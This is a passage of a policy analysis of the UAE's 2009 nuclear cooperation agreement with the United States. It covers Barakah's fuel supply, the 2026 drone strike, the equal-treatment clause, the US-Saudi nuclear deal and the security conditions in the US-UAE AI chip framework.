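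That reliance became more awkward after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The UAE did not join Western sanctions and could keep buying, but how much of its uranium now comes from Tenex is not public. In December 2023, ENEC (2023) announced its first contract with Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state company that is the world's largest uranium producer. The contract gave ENEC another source of uranium but did not add another enricher. World Nuclear News' *ENEC and Kazatomprom sign commercial uranium contract* reported that the companies kept the quantities and prices confidential.

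### One factory, then two

Enriched uranium from different suppliers is interchangeable, but fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, are built to fit a particular reactor design. Each Barakah reactor holds 241 assemblies, and for years KEPCO Nuclear Fuel made all of them in South Korea. A long strike or a fire at the company's factory could have left ENEC without new fuel, no matter how many enrichers it had under contract.

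ENEC has been working to fix this weakness. In January 2024 it opened a tender for a factory in the UAE to make the assemblies. Article 7 allows such a factory. In July 2025 ENEC signed a contract with the French company Framatome, which will make assemblies at its plant in Richland, Washington. Framatome has already supplied more than 6,000 assemblies for reactors of the same design family, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *ENEC and Framatome sign nuclear fuel supply agreement*. In November 2025 Framatome announced that it had made the first few assemblies for ENEC, which will test them before using the new fuel commercially.

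South Korea remains the main source of Barakah's fuel. On 1 December 2026, KEPCO Nuclear Fuel confirmed that it would supply six more cycles of fuel after the first 12, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026). A cycle is the time between refuellings of one reactor, usually about 18 months for this type. The first 12 cycles appear to be three for each reactor, as the 2017 Korean operating contract provided. If so, six more would keep all four reactors running for a little over two years.

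The Framatome contract shifts some of ENEC's dependence from Korea to the United States. Each export of assemblies made in Richland needs an American licence. Since 2024, US law has also barred imports of Russian enriched uranium without a government waiver, so ENEC will probably have to send Framatome uranium from elsewhere. Article 4(5), the American promise of timely exports, has had little to apply to so far because so little of Barakah's fuel came from the United States. It will start to matter once Richland supplies the plant commercially.

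### Deliveries and stocks

There is no public report of any supplier refusing or interrupting a fuel delivery to Barakah. Unit 2's annual output also shows no dip that would suggest a shortage. It produced between 9.9 and 10.3 terawatt-hours every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Barakah 2*.

ENEC has not published the size of its fuel stock. It may have built up a large one without intending to, because its contracts provided for deliveries from 2014 or 2015 and the first reactor did not start until 2020. But ENEC had negotiated flexible volumes, so it may have postponed some deliveries.

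Even without fuel in storage, a nuclear plant has a reserve inside its reactors. Each fuel assembly can last up to six years, according to ENEC's *Fuelling the Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant*, and operators replace only part of the core at each refuelling. If a supplier stopped deliveries the day after a refuelling, the reactor would not be affected for about a year and a half, which would give diplomats time to negotiate and ENEC time to find another seller. Gas plants have much less protection, because a closed pipeline affects them almost at once. In 2009 the UAE was importing roughly 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day through a pipeline from Qatar, according to the Congressional Research Service.

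### What happens to the spent fuel

The UAE has not solved the problem of its spent fuel. Article 4(5) requires the United States only to "consider" feasible ways to assist with storage and disposal. None of the contracts ENEC announced in 2012 provided for the fuel leasing the UAE had hoped for in 2008.

Under the current plan, spent fuel stays in pools beside the reactors for up to 20 years, though the operator may move it into dry storage after six. A new state body would then take ownership of the fuel. The plant will discharge about 105 tonnes a year, for a total of around 2,000 tonnes by the early 2040s, when the oldest fuel will have spent 20 years in the pools.

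The UAE is pursuing both a national and a regional disposal site. It could also send its spent fuel abroad, possibly to France or Russia. French law requires foreign customers to take back the waste left after reprocessing, so the UAE would still need somewhere to bury it. In 2019 an ENEC delegation toured Russian storage and reprocessing sites after renewing an agreement with Tenex to study the options, according to World Nuclear News' *Enec and Tenex renew MoU on nuclear fuel cycle management*.

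Whether the UAE may use the Russian option depends on where each batch of fuel came from. The United States has approved shipments to France in advance, but not to Russia. Under Article 5, fuel supplied from the United States cannot leave the UAE, or go into a storage site, unless both governments agree. American pumps probably do not trigger this rule, because the agreement treats them as components, while the consent rights apply to material and "equipment", meaning whole reactors and anything else the two governments have designated. Fuel made in Richland plainly does trigger it, so Washington will have a say over where every American assembly goes after ENEC uses it.

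### The drone strike of May 2026

On 17 May 2026, during the war with Iran, a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah plant and started a fire. Unit 3 lost off-site power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal.

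The main danger was the loss of outside power, because fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down and pumps need electricity to carry that heat away. If the grid and the diesel generators both fail for long enough, the core can melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* quoted the Emirati regulator as saying at the time that "all units are operating as normal", but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned the UN Security Council that a direct hit on a reactor could release a great deal of radioactivity.

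The Arms Control Association describes the drone strike on Barakah as the first known military attack to cut off outside power to an operating commercial reactor. The association seems to overlook November 2022, when Russian missiles hit Ukraine's grid and several nuclear plants lost their connection to it. The Barakah strike still differed in that the drone hit the plant's own site.

The UAE blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq for the attack, according to an AFP report in Space War, *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it is true, the most likely motive was the UAE's close security relationship with the United States, which also helped it get the reactors. The war also reached Emirati data centres.

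The UAE restored outside power to the plant the next day, and a month later the head of the regulator was reviewing scheduled refuelling work there, as Rasheed reported in *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety*. An IAEA team spent eight days in the country in October and concluded that the response to the drone strike had been effective, but recommended making critical infrastructure more reliable and resilient, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

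No fuel company or government withheld supplies from Barakah. An Emirati enrichment plant would not have kept the pumps running, and it would have been another target. But the attack is evidence against the hope that a country makes itself safer by openly renouncing enrichment, since Barakah is as clearly civilian as a nuclear plant can be.

War could still interrupt the fuel supply. Barakah is on the Gulf coast, so ships from South Korea must pass through the Strait of Hormuz to reach it. But a year's fuel for all four reactors contains little more than 100 tonnes of uranium, and trucks could carry it overland from Fujairah, an Emirati port outside the strait. Oil and gas exporters cannot bypass the strait as easily.

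### Whether the renunciation was necessary

The UAE now gets about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and no fuel shortages have been reported. Supporters of the 2009 bargain can fairly point to this record, but there is little sign that the renunciation helped secure the fuel.

Urenco, Orano and Tenex sell enrichment to electricity companies around the world, many of them in countries that never gave up the legal option to enrich uranium themselves. Russia built and fuelled a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr while Iran was enriching uranium in its own plants. Russia was therefore unlikely to insist that the UAE renounce enrichment, and Tenex, the Russian supplier, claimed the biggest share of the Emirati contracts.

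Two of the three shortlisted bids, from KEPCO and GE Hitachi, relied on American technology and so needed a 123 agreement. Areva's might have gone ahead without one, since France had its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the UAE. But it would have been a poor substitute, because the EPRs Areva began building in Finland in 2005 and France in 2007 took about 17 years each, although two in China took only nine. KEPCO's first unit at Barakah took less than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, including delays. The 123 agreement was therefore valuable to the UAE because it allowed ENEC to choose KEPCO.

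The agreement may not have needed Article 7. The Congressional Research Service noted that Turkey and Egypt both had active 123 agreements in 2009, and that neither had accepted an obligation like it. Each later ordered four reactors from Russia. The UAE had a worse reputation in Congress than Turkey, so it may have needed to offer more. The January 2009 version, with its pledge in the preamble, might have been enough after a longer fight.

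The Emirati policy of not enriching uranium probably made American consent, and therefore the Korean reactors, easier and quicker to get. Making that policy a binding obligation may have only smoothed the agreement's passage through Congress. The UAE would very likely have received the fuel anyway. Supply conditions have also been fairly easy, with several willing sellers and a plant that has been running for only six years. No supplier's government has yet tried to use Barakah's fuel to pressure the UAE, so the American promise to "endeavor" remains untested.

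## Equal treatment and the US-Saudi nuclear agreement

The first country to give up a capability risks seeing later ones get better terms. Once the UAE had renounced enrichment, it had little left to bargain with on that subject, while a neighbour that held out could still demand concessions. If the United States wanted the neighbour's business badly enough, it might accept a weaker commitment, leaving the UAE with worse terms because it had been more willing to agree.

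Equal treatment mattered to the UAE's security as well as its pride. Renouncing enrichment is a small disadvantage while no rival in the region has an enrichment plant, but a larger one once a rival does, because that rival could move towards a bomb faster than the UAE could respond. How much the UAE gave up in the 2009 agreement therefore depended partly on what the United States would later agree with other countries.

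Trade negotiators deal with this problem through most-favoured-nation clauses, which require a seller that gives another buyer better terms to extend them to the earlier buyer too. A strong clause also makes the better offer less likely, since the seller would have to make every concession twice. It gives countries less reason to hold out, because one that signs early will not end up with worse terms than one that waits. The United States had its own interest in this, as Obama told Congress that the Emirati agreement could serve as a model for the region.

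### The clause in the Agreed Minute

The UAE's equal-treatment clause is the last item in the Agreed Minute. In the U.S. Government text, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms for nuclear cooperation "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it may grant, in an agreement of the same kind, to any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details of them and for consultations, in which the United States must discuss "the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality. The clause does not require the United States to offer an amendment, and Article 7, the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, stays in force during the talks. Article 14 allows amendments only if both governments agree, and an amended agreement would have to go back to Congress.

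Even the right to information is limited, because Washington must supply details only as far as its own laws and its agreements with the other state allow. It could probably use this exception to withhold a classified document.

An Emirati lawyer could argue that "shall be" creates an obligation of its own, which a better deal for a neighbour would breach. But the next sentence of the clause, which begins "If this is, at any time, not the case", prescribes only information and talks, and the remedies in Article 13 do not cover the clause. If the United States consulted in good faith and then refused to change anything, the UAE would have a grievance but no right to start enriching uranium.

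Descriptions of the clause often make it sound stronger than it is. The Arms Control Association (2026) wrote that the UAE "could renegotiate" its agreement. Nour Eid, a researcher in Paris, told the German broadcaster DW that the Emiratis "reserve the right to renegotiate their terms". Both are correct only if renegotiating means asking for new terms. The UAE could have asked without the clause, because Article 14 lets either government request a review at any time, including in response to "regional and international nonproliferation developments". The clause adds a standard of comparison and a claim to see the other country's terms.

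Obama's message to Congress traced the clause to the 1981 nuclear agreement with Egypt. That agreement was still in force in 2009 and did not require Egypt to forgo enrichment, so on a literal reading the UAE's terms were less favourable than Egypt's from the day the UAE signed. But the clause mentions "improved terms", which suggests that the negotiators had only later deals in mind. Article 4 also describes the UAE's decision to forgo enrichment as "voluntary", which would help an American lawyer argue that the United States never imposed the ban.

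### The Iran deal of 2015

The bargain first came under strain because of Iran, which had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, but to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years.

That autumn Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described a telephone call with Ambassador Al Otaiba, who had signed the 2009 agreement for the UAE. According to an Associated Press report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Royce said Al Otaiba had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its pledge. Royce said the ambassador argued that America's worst enemy had now won a right to enrich uranium and that America's friends would want the same right.

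The evidence for this is thin. Royce gave only his side of a private call, and he opposed the Iran deal partly because he expected it to spread enrichment. He acknowledged that Al Otaiba had not explicitly said the UAE was abandoning its commitments. The embassy told the Associated Press in a one-sentence reply that the government "has not formally changed its views or perspective" on the agreement. Frank Klotz, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, told a House hearing in September that he did not know of any Emirati approach.

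Royce's story is still plausible, because the embassy did not deny the call and the word "formally" did not rule out informal complaints. A private warning to a congressman would have been an easy way to remind Washington that the UAE expected something in return for its restraint.

The equal-treatment clause gave the UAE little basis for using the Iran deal to seek better terms. The clause compares the UAE's terms with those in a US agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation, whereas the Iran deal was an arms-control agreement, even though it had an annex on civil nuclear projects. Iran had built its enrichment plants without American help, and the United States was trying to limit them. The UAE could have asked for a review under Article 14, but no public record shows that it did.

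The UAE kept to the ban and started its first reactor in 2020. By then Trump had pulled the United States out of the Iran deal, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The UAE should worry most about a rival that can enrich, but the equal-treatment clause offers no protection against one, such as Iran, that develops the ability without an American agreement.

### Who else accepted the gold standard

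Few countries followed the Emirati example. Taiwan did, in an agreement that took effect in 2014. Taiwan was in a poor position to refuse because it depended on the United States for its security and Washington had shut down its secret weapons programme in the 1980s. In its agreement of the same year, Vietnam stated only that it intended to rely on the market for nuclear fuel. Talks with Jordan, which has its own uranium deposits, stalled over the American demand that it renounce enrichment.

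South Korea, which built the UAE's reactors, got better terms than the UAE. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium to just under 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission agrees. The Arms Control Association reports that Trump dropped American opposition to enrichment under this provision in November 2025, and that the two governments are negotiating the scope of a Korean programme that would not use US technology. The UAE cannot invoke its equal-treatment clause over South Korea's terms, because South Korea is not in the Middle East.

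The United States therefore never made renunciation a general condition of its nuclear agreements. It was much more consistent about the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states and Euratom have ratified one, and the United States has rarely made agreements with partners that had none. The association names India, Argentina and Brazil as exceptions. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that sell nuclear technology, has asked its members to require the protocol or a comparable arrangement before exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology, though its guidelines are not binding.

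### What Saudi Arabia got

Saudi Arabia refused both demands for more than a decade and got an agreement without either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the two governments declared negotiations complete in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026 and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July. Washington announced it the same day. The administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August, and Congress printed it as House Document 119-191.

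Before Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant, the two governments will carry out a two-year joint study, which begins when the agreement takes effect. After that, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", according to text quoted by the Arms Control Association. The initial limit is 5 per cent uranium-235, which a second joint study could raise to 20 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, a plant must remove about 965 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 27 more.

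The governments will also consult on whether the United States should transfer enrichment plants or technology, which it has never done for a non-nuclear-weapon state. The agreement bars sharing certain data, such as centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and operate in Saudi Arabia while keeping Saudi staff away from the machines.

The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another foreign partner after ten years. This provision may be in one of the agreement's two side letters, which remain classified. If the report is correct, Saudi Arabia would have to wait at most ten years, while the UAE's ban has no end date.

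A bilateral safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors will carry it out, but only at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. They can get access to these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia must give the agency a list of these sites, with a description of each building, and a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work.

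Inspectors get no new powers elsewhere in the country. In *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Arms Control Association pointed out that the arrangement gives them no access to uranium mines or to centrifuge workshops that hold no nuclear material, and does not ensure access to undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments need only consult the agency about how to resolve it. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies was criticizing the deal when he called it "a revolutionary new approach" to non-proliferation, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

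| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned, with no end date | Possible after a two-year study and written US consent |
| Highest level | None | 5%, then up to 20% after a second study |
| US enrichment technology | No transfers under the agreement | The governments will consult on transfers |
| Additional Protocol | Required before US exports | Not required |
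| Choice of suppliers | Open | Saudi Arabia agrees to partner with "qualified suppliers" |

Saudi Arabia got worse terms on suppliers than the UAE. It agreed to choose suppliers from an approved list for its reactors, fuel and other fuel-cycle work. The list favours American companies, although the two governments can add others. The UAE was free to hire a Korean builder and buy Russian enrichment services.

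Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a strong case for invoking its equal-treatment clause, mainly because Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, has renounced nothing. American lawyers could reply that Saudi Arabia has been promised only a study, but that would not address this difference. A stronger reply would be that each agreement is a package, so a country asking for the Saudi terms on enrichment should also accept the Saudi terms on suppliers. The clause does not specify whether to compare the agreements as a whole or line by line.

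### Trump's two conditions

On 23 July, the day after the administration announced the agreement, Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE, Bahrain and others recognised Israel. The announcement had not mentioned this condition (Michigan Public, 2026). Trump also declared, "There will be no enrichment of material!" (Mills, 2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called this an "abrupt turnabout".

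Neither condition is in the agreement, and a month later the administration sent Congress the original text. On 3 December, Eid wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026) that White House officials still insisted cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the accords. Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them, though in the past they have said they would recognise Israel only if it made genuine moves towards a Palestinian state.

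A social media post cannot amend an agreement, but Trump can act on the post by delaying the agreement's entry into force, holding up exports, or refusing the written consent required to enrich covered uranium. A later president could promptly give that consent. Saudi Arabia's restraint would then depend on who was president, while the UAE's is a legal obligation that remains in force when presidents change.

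The condition on Israel also puts the UAE in an odd position. It renounced enrichment in 2009 and recognised Israel in 2020, but its nuclear agreement is less generous than that of Saudi Arabia, which has done neither.

### The agreement in Congress

Opponents would need majorities in both chambers of Congress to block the agreement during the 90-day review, and then two-thirds of each to override a likely veto. That standard has never been easy to meet, and Republicans control both chambers until January.

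In September, House Democrats proposed a measure to strike down the deal, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a disapproval resolution on 15 October, as Merkley's office announced in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

Some Republicans were uneasy too. Senator John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with the agreement as presented, but added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." John Barrasso warned that the agreement could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment, Davenport reported. When Marco Rubio was a senator, he and Markey wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and to adopt the Additional Protocol. As Secretary of State, Rubio co-signed the memorandum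 that accompanied the agreement, which contains neither requirement.

Several opponents used the Emirati agreement as their standard. Representative Brad Sherman wrote that Congress should approve the Saudi deal only with "the same gold-standard safeguards as our deal with the UAE", according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*.

On 1 December, Merkley and Markey expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next. In the Reuters report *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Zengerle (2026) judged the resolution unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. No result had been reported by 5 December. AGSI expects the agreement to come into force later in the month.

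Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but the new Congress will meet too late to use the review period. It could still pass a law that attaches conditions to nuclear exports, such as adoption of the Additional Protocol. Congress similarly tied export licences under the agreement with China to a certification that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions. Trump could veto a new law, so the incoming majority may find it easier to slow the Saudi agreement through hearings and budgets. By the end of November, the current Congress had held no public hearings on the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

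### Whether American involvement adds control

The administration does not accept that it has lowered its standards. Wright said the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presented them as the foundation of a decades-long partnership worth many billions of dollars. According to i24NEWS's *'The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons'*, Trump wrote in a letter defending the deal that the kingdom "strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons".

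Defenders also make the more serious argument that Saudi Arabia could build reactors without the United States. Russia and China have both bid to build them, and their offers tend to carry fewer conditions, Eid told DW. The NPT already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under ordinary safeguards. An American agreement at least gives Washington a veto over enriching the uranium it covers, and gives inspectors extra access to some sites. On this view, the United States could never have secured the gold standard, because Saudi Arabia had refused it for more than a decade.

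The argument is convincing for reactors. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two reactors from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. None of these companies is American, but KEPCO's design has American origins, and the agreement would make a Korean sale easier, as the UAE's agreement did. If Russia or China won the contract instead, the United States would have much less say over the fuel.

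The argument that Saudi Arabia could turn to other suppliers is weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Rosatom makes money by selling fuel for the life of its reactors, so it has little reason to help a customer make its own. Pakistan is another possible supplier, since it has centrifuges and close military ties with Saudi Arabia and is not a member of the group, but a sale would do both countries serious political damage. Without the American agreement, Saudi Arabia would most likely have had no enrichment plant for some years.

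An American-run plant would also have risks. Saudi Arabia could seize it after a quarrel, or learn more than intended through the joint study and its own nuclear regulator. Iran attacked Gulf countries in 2026 and might well target such a plant in another war. The United States also has little civil enrichment capacity to spare and is trying to replace Russian supplies at home.

The critics' strongest argument concerns inspections. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would seek a bomb as soon as possible if Iran built one. A state with that policy is more likely to work on a weapon at an undeclared site than in a plant staffed by Americans, and the agreement gives inspectors no new right to look for such sites. The UAE accepted that kind of inspection in 2009 under the Additional Protocol. If Washington had insisted on the Protocol and conceded on enrichment, the claim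 that American involvement brings more control would be much easier to believe.

Few countries had accepted the gold standard, so critics who say the deal abandons it overstate the loss. But while many American agreements have left out a renunciation of enrichment, the Saudi agreement also opens the way to a transfer of enrichment technology, and it gives up the Additional Protocol in a region where the United States has just fought a war over enrichment. The next country Washington asks to renounce enrichment will presumably cite Saudi Arabia and wait for a better offer.

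The UAE's clause was supposed to discourage such an offer. It did not, probably because it only required the United States to hold talks with the UAE, which was too small a burden to outweigh a deal worth billions of dollars.

### What the UAE has asked for

It is not clear that the UAE has asked for anything, but outsiders have predicted how the US-Saudi agreement might affect it. DW expected the agreement to upset the Emiratis, and *How the Iran war has deepened Saudi-UAE rivalry* (Sherwin, Semenova and Pitt, 2026) called it a likely "new layer" of a bitter rivalry. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that Yoel Guzansky of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies said it might lead the UAE to reverse course on its own agreement.

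Hacohen and Nachtigal (2026) went further in *Trump in Trouble*, an article for the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, writing that Abu Dhabi was demanding to reopen its agreement. They credited The New York Times, but the article is poor evidence for a formal request because it quotes no Emirati official and ends with the question of whether Abu Dhabi would use its right at all.

The UAE may have raised the matter privately, since the clause does not require either government to publish a request. The UAE also has good reasons to wait. The Saudi agreement is not yet in force, and Trump has said there will be no enrichment under it. An Emirati enrichment plant would make no more commercial sense now than it did in 2009. Eid told DW that Saudi Arabia is 10 to 20 years away from nuclear power, let alone weapons. Publicly demanding the right to enrich would also damage a reputation the UAE still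 advertises, while it wants American chips.

Asking for details of the Saudi terms would be a less risky first step, because it would commit the UAE to nothing. It would also force Washington to decide whether to show the classified side letters to a close partner. If talks followed, the UAE might do better to seek something it needs more than centrifuges, such as a firmer promise of fuel after 2039.

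The UAE would have even less basis for claiming equal treatment on chips than on nuclear cooperation, because the published text of the May 2025 AI framework does not promise it terms at least as good as Saudi Arabia's.

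## The security conditions in the AI deal

A security condition limits how a buyer may use something it has bought. It might require the buyer to keep the goods in one place, admit inspectors or turn away certain customers. A renunciation, such as the UAE's ban on enrichment plants, limits what the buyer may have, whoever supplies it. The 2009 nuclear agreement also contains security conditions, such as a ban on using American reactor parts for military purposes.

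Most of the security conditions in the AI deal's published terms respond to American worries about China. Those worries centred on G42 well before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.

### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

Until late 2023, G42 relied on equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions. Biden administration officials pressed G42 to drop Huawei and other Chinese partners, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2023). In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024) alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported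 the Chinese military.

By then G42 had publicly chosen the United States over China. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023. G42 representatives later told CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. One admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove the Huawei equipment.

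The evidence that G42 removed the hardware is fairly good, but its sale of Chinese investments is less convincing. In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, had taken over G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so the shares remained under his oversight. Bloomberg also referred to a "secret deal" between G42 and the Biden administration in 2023. Without its text, outsiders cannot tell whether the transfer broke the deal or only embarrassed its negotiators.

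CSIS also found it odd that China did not complain publicly when G42 dropped Huawei, since it has retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. CSIS suspected a quiet understanding between the Chinese and Emirati governments. China may simply have wanted to protect its other business in the UAE, which was considerable. G42's break with China did not extend to the rest of the Emirati technology industry. The state telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered its data centres and other infrastructure. In 2021, e& had owned 40 per cent of Khazna, which develops Microsoft's AI data centres in the country.

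### The assurances behind Microsoft's investment

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, along with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" (Microsoft, 2024). Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which consulted both governments while drafting it. According to a later account by Microsoft, it commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. It also covers "know your customer" checks, in which a provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it.

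G42 also promised to move its data platform and other important systems to Microsoft's cloud, which gave an American company a much closer view of its work. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it pushed out Huawei. Some members of Congress wanted more information first, and in July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a letter asking for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese government and military.

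A contract between two companies is a weak basis for national security, since the parties can amend it or choose not to enforce it. Export licences gave the US government a stronger tool, because BIS can punish a company under American law for breaking a licence condition. Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licences to ship chips to the UAE by meeting cybersecurity and national security conditions. The licences it received from the Trump administration in September 2025 came with safeguards that Microsoft described as "updated and stringent". Neither BIS nor Microsoft has published the conditions.

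### The terms of the May 2025 framework

The framework's published text contains very little about security. In the version from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments agree to protect critical technologies under their "joint commitments", and the campus is to meet "robust US security standards". The text does not list the commitments or name the standards. Officials gave more detail in separate statements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) covered diversion, Emirati regulations and investment, while the U.S. Department of Commerce described who would run and use the data centres.

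| Subject | What officials announced | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The UAE will take strong measures to prevent it | The measures and any penalties |
| Emirati rules | The UAE will align its national security regulations further with American ones | Which regulations, and by when |
| Operation | American companies will run the data centres | What happens at sites that G42 runs itself |
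| Customers | The two governments will improve customer checks, and computing power is for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | How a provider wins or loses approval |
| Investment | The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own | The total cost and the schedule |

Of these terms, operation by American companies probably adds the most security. An American cloud company controls the accounts and keeps the records, and US prosecutors can prosecute it in the United States if it serves a barred customer. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would authorise data centres with advanced chips only if they worked with approved operators and cloud providers. His examples included Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

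Aligning Emirati regulations with American ones could also help, because it could make diversion a crime in the UAE as well as in the United States. But the White House did not name a specific law, whereas the UAE put its ban on enrichment into a public statute in 2009.

The investment term is part of the price of the deal rather than a security condition, because a data centre in Texas does nothing to keep chips in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE had reaffirmed the framework's investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The framework's four published paragraphs contain no such commitment. They mention an Emirati investment programme and include a promise to make investing in the United States more efficient. The bureau may have been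 using "framework" loosely, but the two governments more likely agreed on a longer document that they have not released.

Other terms are known only from the press. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* repeated earlier reports that a fifth of the chips, up to 100,000 a year, would go directly to G42, and the rest to projects run by American companies. The split matters for security because no American operator would control access to the chips in G42's own clusters.

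### How chips could reach China

A Chinese buyer that cannot order advanced chips openly needs an intermediary. A company in a permitted country orders servers for a data centre, names itself as the end user, then repackages the servers and ships them to the buyer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged people associated with the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers this way through Southeast Asia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimated that the alleged diversion involved about 80,000 chips.

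The prosecutors alleged that the intermediary could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. A seller can check for this before shipping by comparing each order with the buyer's floor space and power supply.

After delivery, the main check is an inventory. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Only Nvidia's count revealed the gap of about 50,000 chips. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

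David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in July 2025 that counting chips in the UAE would be easy. He said the newest hardware is about 2.4 metres tall and weighs 1,600 kilograms, and that an inspector can simply visit a data centre and "count the racks" (The National (2025)). Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips each, so an inspector would notice if 50,000 chips were missing, because about 700 racks weighing more than 1,100 tonnes in total would be gone. But smugglers move heavy servers by ordinary freight, and weight did not prevent the shipments alleged in the Supermicro case. An inspector would also have to open some racks and check serial numbers, because a rack with its boards removed looks much the same from the outside.

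Electricity use is another way to check whether chips have been removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, removing 50,000 chips from a busy site would cut its demand by about 100 megawatts. The check works less well at a site where many chips sit idle or new ones arrive every week.

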